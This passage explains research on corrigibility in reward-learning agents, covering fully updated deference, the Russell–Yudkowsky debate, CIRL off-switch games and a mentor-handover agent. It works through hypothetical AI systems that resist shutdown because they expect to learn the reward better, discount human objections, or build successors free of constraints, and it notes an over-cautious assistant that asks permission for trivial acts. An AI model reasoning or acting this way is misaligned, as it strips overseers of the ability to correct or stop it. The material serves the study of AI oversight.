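The shared part doesn't appear in the second formula. With five models and a private variance of 1, the expected disagreement is 0.8 whether or not the models share an error. The error in their average has a variance of 0.2 if they share no error and 1.2 if the shared part also has a variance of 1. Afrin and Shihab prove that, without further assumptions, no analysis of the scores alone can separate a shared error from a real difference in quality. Without those assumptions, separating the two requires evidence from outside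 the ensemble.

They also compared ways of combining scores from five models that judged answers to maths problems, with 32 candidate answers per problem. The average of all five picked better answers than single models. None of the alternatives, including a penalty for disagreement and taking the lowest score, clearly beat the plain average. Only 3% of the candidate answers were correct, so the test could easily have missed a modest benefit.

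The reward structures a sampler visits are also an ensemble, and they all draw on the same list of features. In the earlier example, where the robot's list contained sunshine but not the flower bed, every sampled structure gives the flowers a weight of zero. After 800 walks, almost all the samples agree that the robot should cross the bed to stay in the shade. A penalty for disagreement wouldn't stop it, and a robot that asks only when its samples disagree wouldn't ask.

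## Does the caution last as evidence accumulates?

A robot that asks only because it is uncertain will stop asking once it has learned all it can from the person. If it has learned the wrong reward, the person can no longer correct it, because the robot expects to gain nothing by listening. The usual statement of this problem is *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on Arbital, a website about mathematics and AI safety.

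### The option of staying on

Arbital's example is an AI with three candidate reward functions, R₁, R₂ and R₃, each with a probability of 1/3. No single outcome does well under all three. The AI assumes that people know which function is correct and would do fairly well by it if left to themselves. It begins to act on R₁, and its programmers walk towards the off switch. Given its assumptions, this means that R₁ is wrong, so R₂ and R₃ now have a probability of 1/2 each. With some made-up rewards, its options are:

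| What the AI does | Reward if R₂ is correct | Reward if R₃ is correct | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on R₂ | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Acts on R₃ | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Takes the best compromise | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Shuts down and leaves the rest to people | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Stays on, finds out which is correct, then acts on it | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Without the last row, the AI shuts down, even though it could do better than people if it knew the right function. The last row removes its incentive to shut down. With these numbers, staying on is better whenever the AI expects to pick the right function more than 70% of the time, so it doesn't need to be sure of learning the answer. Even before it has learned anything, it has a reason to avoid being switched off if it can foresee that it will learn later.

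Arbital explains why giving the AI uncertainty that it can't resolve by watching people doesn't make its caution last. The AI deferred only because it assumed that people's behaviour tracks the correct reward. If that is true, the AI can learn the reward from their behaviour. If it isn't, the AI has no reason to defer, and it acts on the posterior mean, which is the average of the remaining reward functions weighted by their probabilities.

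michaelcohen (2023), in *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain*, concludes that caution depends on how much a learner expects its beliefs to change, not on how uncertain it is. He measures this by the average divergence between the learner's beliefs now and its beliefs m steps later. By this measure, a robot that will never meet anyone who could tell it about wet cement has no reason for caution, however uncertain it is.

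### Is the prior to blame?

One reply is that the argument depends on a bad prior. If the true reward is among the candidates and the AI interprets the evidence correctly, then when it refuses to shut down because it can do better than people, it is right by their own standards. In a comment on michaelcohen's post, the researcher Rohin Shah describes such a system as aligned but not corrigible, meaning that it doesn't let people correct it or switch it off. Shah worries more about the two assumptions. It is hard to write a prior that is sure to include the true reward, and the likelihood function linking behaviour to rewards is a modelling choice that observation can't verify.

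Stuart Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). The blog post gives the example of an AI that is certain people want paperclips and unsure only about the colour. It sincerely asks for their favourite colour, but not whether they want paperclips, and when it hears "red" it fills the universe with red paperclips. Russell objected that this requires a prior that gives every other goal zero probability. He added that if the AI's reward were only 0.1% off, people would still get at least 99.9% of what they could have had, which is probably far more than they could achieve unaided.

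Yudkowsky answered that any learning rule anyone can currently state would end up far from what people value. Russell's figure also assumes that a small error in the reward causes a small loss, but one missing feature can cause a large loss even if the robot has learned every other weight perfectly.

The reply also assumes that the prior is free of the mistakes that people most need an off switch to guard against. As Arbital notes, anyone who could write a prior that reliably led to the right reward could just let the AI act on it. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructs scenarios in which errors in the reward function's parameters remove the incentive to obey shutdown commands. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a game in which a person and a robot share a reward that only the person knows. A comment on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* gives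 the example of an AI so convinced that someone loves vanilla ice cream that it treats a plea for chocolate as a bias.

Russell's other objection was that staying on to observe is itself an action, so the AI would propose it first and wait for approval unless it were certain what the person would decide. Yudkowsky replied that an AI stops exploring when more evidence isn't worth the effort, that this can happen long before it is certain, and that it can anticipate this.

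*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* extends the off-switch game to 100 rounds, and the result partly supports each of them. When the person rejects the robot's first proposal and tells it to shut off, the robot stays on to propose something else. But it does nothing in the meantime, and it is again willing to shut off if the person can also answer "wait".

The argument shows that uncertainty can't make up for a bad prior once learning is finished. It doesn't show how soon learning will finish, and an optimist could hope it takes long enough for people to find the mistakes.

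### How long does a robot keep asking about a feature?

None of these works distinguishes between features that vary in the data, features that don't, and features missing from the list. Extending the argument to these three types of features gives a different answer for each.

Suppose the robot can save one unit of reward by crossing the flower bed, and interrupting the person to ask reduces the reward by 0.1. With the usual slab of width 2 and even prior odds, the gain from asking, before subtracting that 0.1, is:

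| Walks seen | Probability that the bed matters | Best choice without asking | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | Cross | 0.20 |
| 8, with 7 detours | 0.79 | Go round | 0.28 |
| 80, with 70 detours | Almost 1 | Go round | Below 0.001 |

The gain rises at first because the eight walks bring the robot's options closer in expected reward. After 80 walks the robot has stopped asking, for the same reason that Milli and colleagues' robot obeyed less as it learned. This is harmless because the robot has learned to go round.

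Uncertainty about a feature that varies can still last if the person may not have been paying attention. In the earlier example of evenly split walks and a 50% chance of inattention, asking is worth at least about 0.13 after any number of walks, so the robot always has a reason to ask until it gets an answer.

For a listed feature that never varies, such as wet cement, observation alone doesn't reduce the uncertainty, so asking the person is as useful after a thousand walks as before the first. One reliable answer would resolve the uncertainty. The robot could also test the cement by driving onto it and watching the person's reaction, but that would cause the damage the robot is trying to avoid.

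This caution can also disappear without any evidence about cement. Under a beta-binomial prior, the robot may stop asking about cement just because the person turns out not to care about the other features on the list.

The worst case is a missing feature. After watching 80 walks, 55 of them on the shady route, the robot that knows about sunshine but not about flowers prefers to drive across the flower bed in the evening, when the bed is in the shade. The gain from asking first is below 0.001, as it is for the robot that has the bed on its list of features and correctly goes round. Both robots become confident at about the same rate, but the first robot's confidence is unjustified.

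The person can still object, but the robot interprets each objection as one more choice of a sunny route over a shady one. After 80 walks, it has seen 55 choices of shade and 25 of sun, so it needs 30 objections before its estimate changes sign. After 800 walks in the same proportions, it would need 300. More data makes the mistake harder to correct. The pattern in the robot's errors could still reveal the mistake, but only if the designer included a check for it.

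Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, also argues that the danger arises when a learned description of values stops updating from the process it governs. He adds that more behavioural data can't settle what people ought to choose, because a deep commitment, a whim and a misunderstanding can all produce the same choice.

### Reserving probability for "something else"

A designer might try to keep the robot cautious by permanently reserving some probability for a feature that nobody has thought of. Statisticians argued about this in a discussion published in 1962, which *G.A. Barnard* (2017) reprints. Leonard Savage said that any list of hypotheses can be completed by adding "something else", as long as one can honestly consider it improbable. George Barnard asked what the probability is that a penny lands heads if "something else" is true. Without an answer, no observation can raise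 or lower the probability of "something else". Dennis Lindley was content to give it a small probability ε and treat all other probabilities as conditional on nothing new turning up, but Barnard pointed out that ε could be anything up to 1.

Barnard's question applies to the robot that knows only about sunshine. In this example, "something else" has a prior probability of 0.10 and the best listed structure has the other 0.90. The table shows the probability of "something else" after the 80 walks for three possible likelihoods.

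| What "something else" predicts | Bed missing from the list | Bed on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Each walk is a coin toss | 0.003 | Below one in a billion |
| One unknown rate of detours in the morning, another in the evening | Above 0.9999 | 0.02 |
| The same as the best listed structure | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The coin-toss version is useless because even a wrong explanation outperforms it. The version with two rates works very well as an alarm, but only because someone guessed that the time of day would reveal the problem. It also gives the robot no reward to use on another street. Only the last version keeps its probability as evidence accumulates, because it makes no predictions of its own and is in effect a feature that has never varied.

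Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, accept that a catch-all hypothesis has no content beyond "none of the above". They represent it with a set of probability assignments instead of a single one. When someone thinks of a new hypothesis, Wenmackers and Romeijn split it off from the catch-all and keep the ratios between the old hypotheses unchanged. In their example, a food inspector tests five dishes for salmonella and all five are positive. A careless kitchen would produce this result with a probability of only 0.2⁵, or 0.00032, so she begins to suspect her test strips. A robot could add the flower bed in the same way.

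But this rule applies only after someone has thought of a new hypothesis. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that the scheme also loses the usual guarantee that beliefs converge on the true hypothesis, and offers a modified version that keeps a form of that guarantee.

The reserve is a poor guide to action as well. The robot has no values for a feature it can't name, so "something else" can't favour one route over another and can only make asking more attractive. With the same rewards as in the earlier example of an unfamiliar feature, the gain from asking is 2ε. At ε = 0.04 the gain is 0.08, and the robot never asks. At ε = 0.10 the gain is 0.20, and the robot asks about every such action. Approval of one action doesn't use up the reserve, because the next could involve a different unknown feature. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* describes this outcome as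 an assistant that asks permission to pick up a mug, rinse a plate or touch a cushion, and calls it practically useless.

### Making the reserve depend on novelty

A reserve would be more useful if it grew in unfamiliar situations and shrank in familiar ones. The closest formal version is in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026). The agent in that paper receives rewards between 0 and 1, but its prior also allows a reward of −L, which it has never received. Whenever the best value it can expect falls to −1 or below, a trusted mentor, such as a human operator, chooses the action.

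The prior covers every computable environment, including ones in which everything goes wrong after a particular event. The easier the event is to describe, the more probability these environments get. When a simple event happens for the first time, the agent has no experience that rules these environments out, so the predicted value drops and the mentor takes over. If L is large enough for a given event, the agent will never be the first to cause it, but this protection weakens as the event becomes familiar.

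This agent doesn't ask forever. The expected number of steps on which it hands over for safety is at most

L / (1 − γ) × ln(1/w)

where γ is the discount factor and w is the prior probability of the true environment. With L = 10, γ = 0.9 and w = 1/1,000, the bound is about 690 steps over the agent's whole lifetime. The agent also lets mentors act at random times in order to learn from them, but less and less often. Protection against more complicated events is expensive. Each extra bit needed to describe the event doubles the L that the guarantee requires, and with it the bound on handovers.

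The ideal agent isn't computable, and it avoids good novelties as well as bad ones. It also observes its rewards directly, whereas a robot in inverse reward learning has to infer them from behaviour. Ebtekar and Cohen warn that the agent might build a successor without the same constraints, which a mentor may be unable to stop.

The fully updated argument doesn't apply to their agent because its program contains an override. The part that chooses actions plans as if it would never hand over control. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, also suggest a rule that doesn't depend on uncertainty. The rule gives a shutdown instruction strict priority, so no amount of task reward can outweigh it. A robot with this rule would still shut down after it had learned everything else. But the preference has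 to reverse when the person wants the robot to stay on, and Benavoli and colleagues note that this reversal is hard to learn from preference data.
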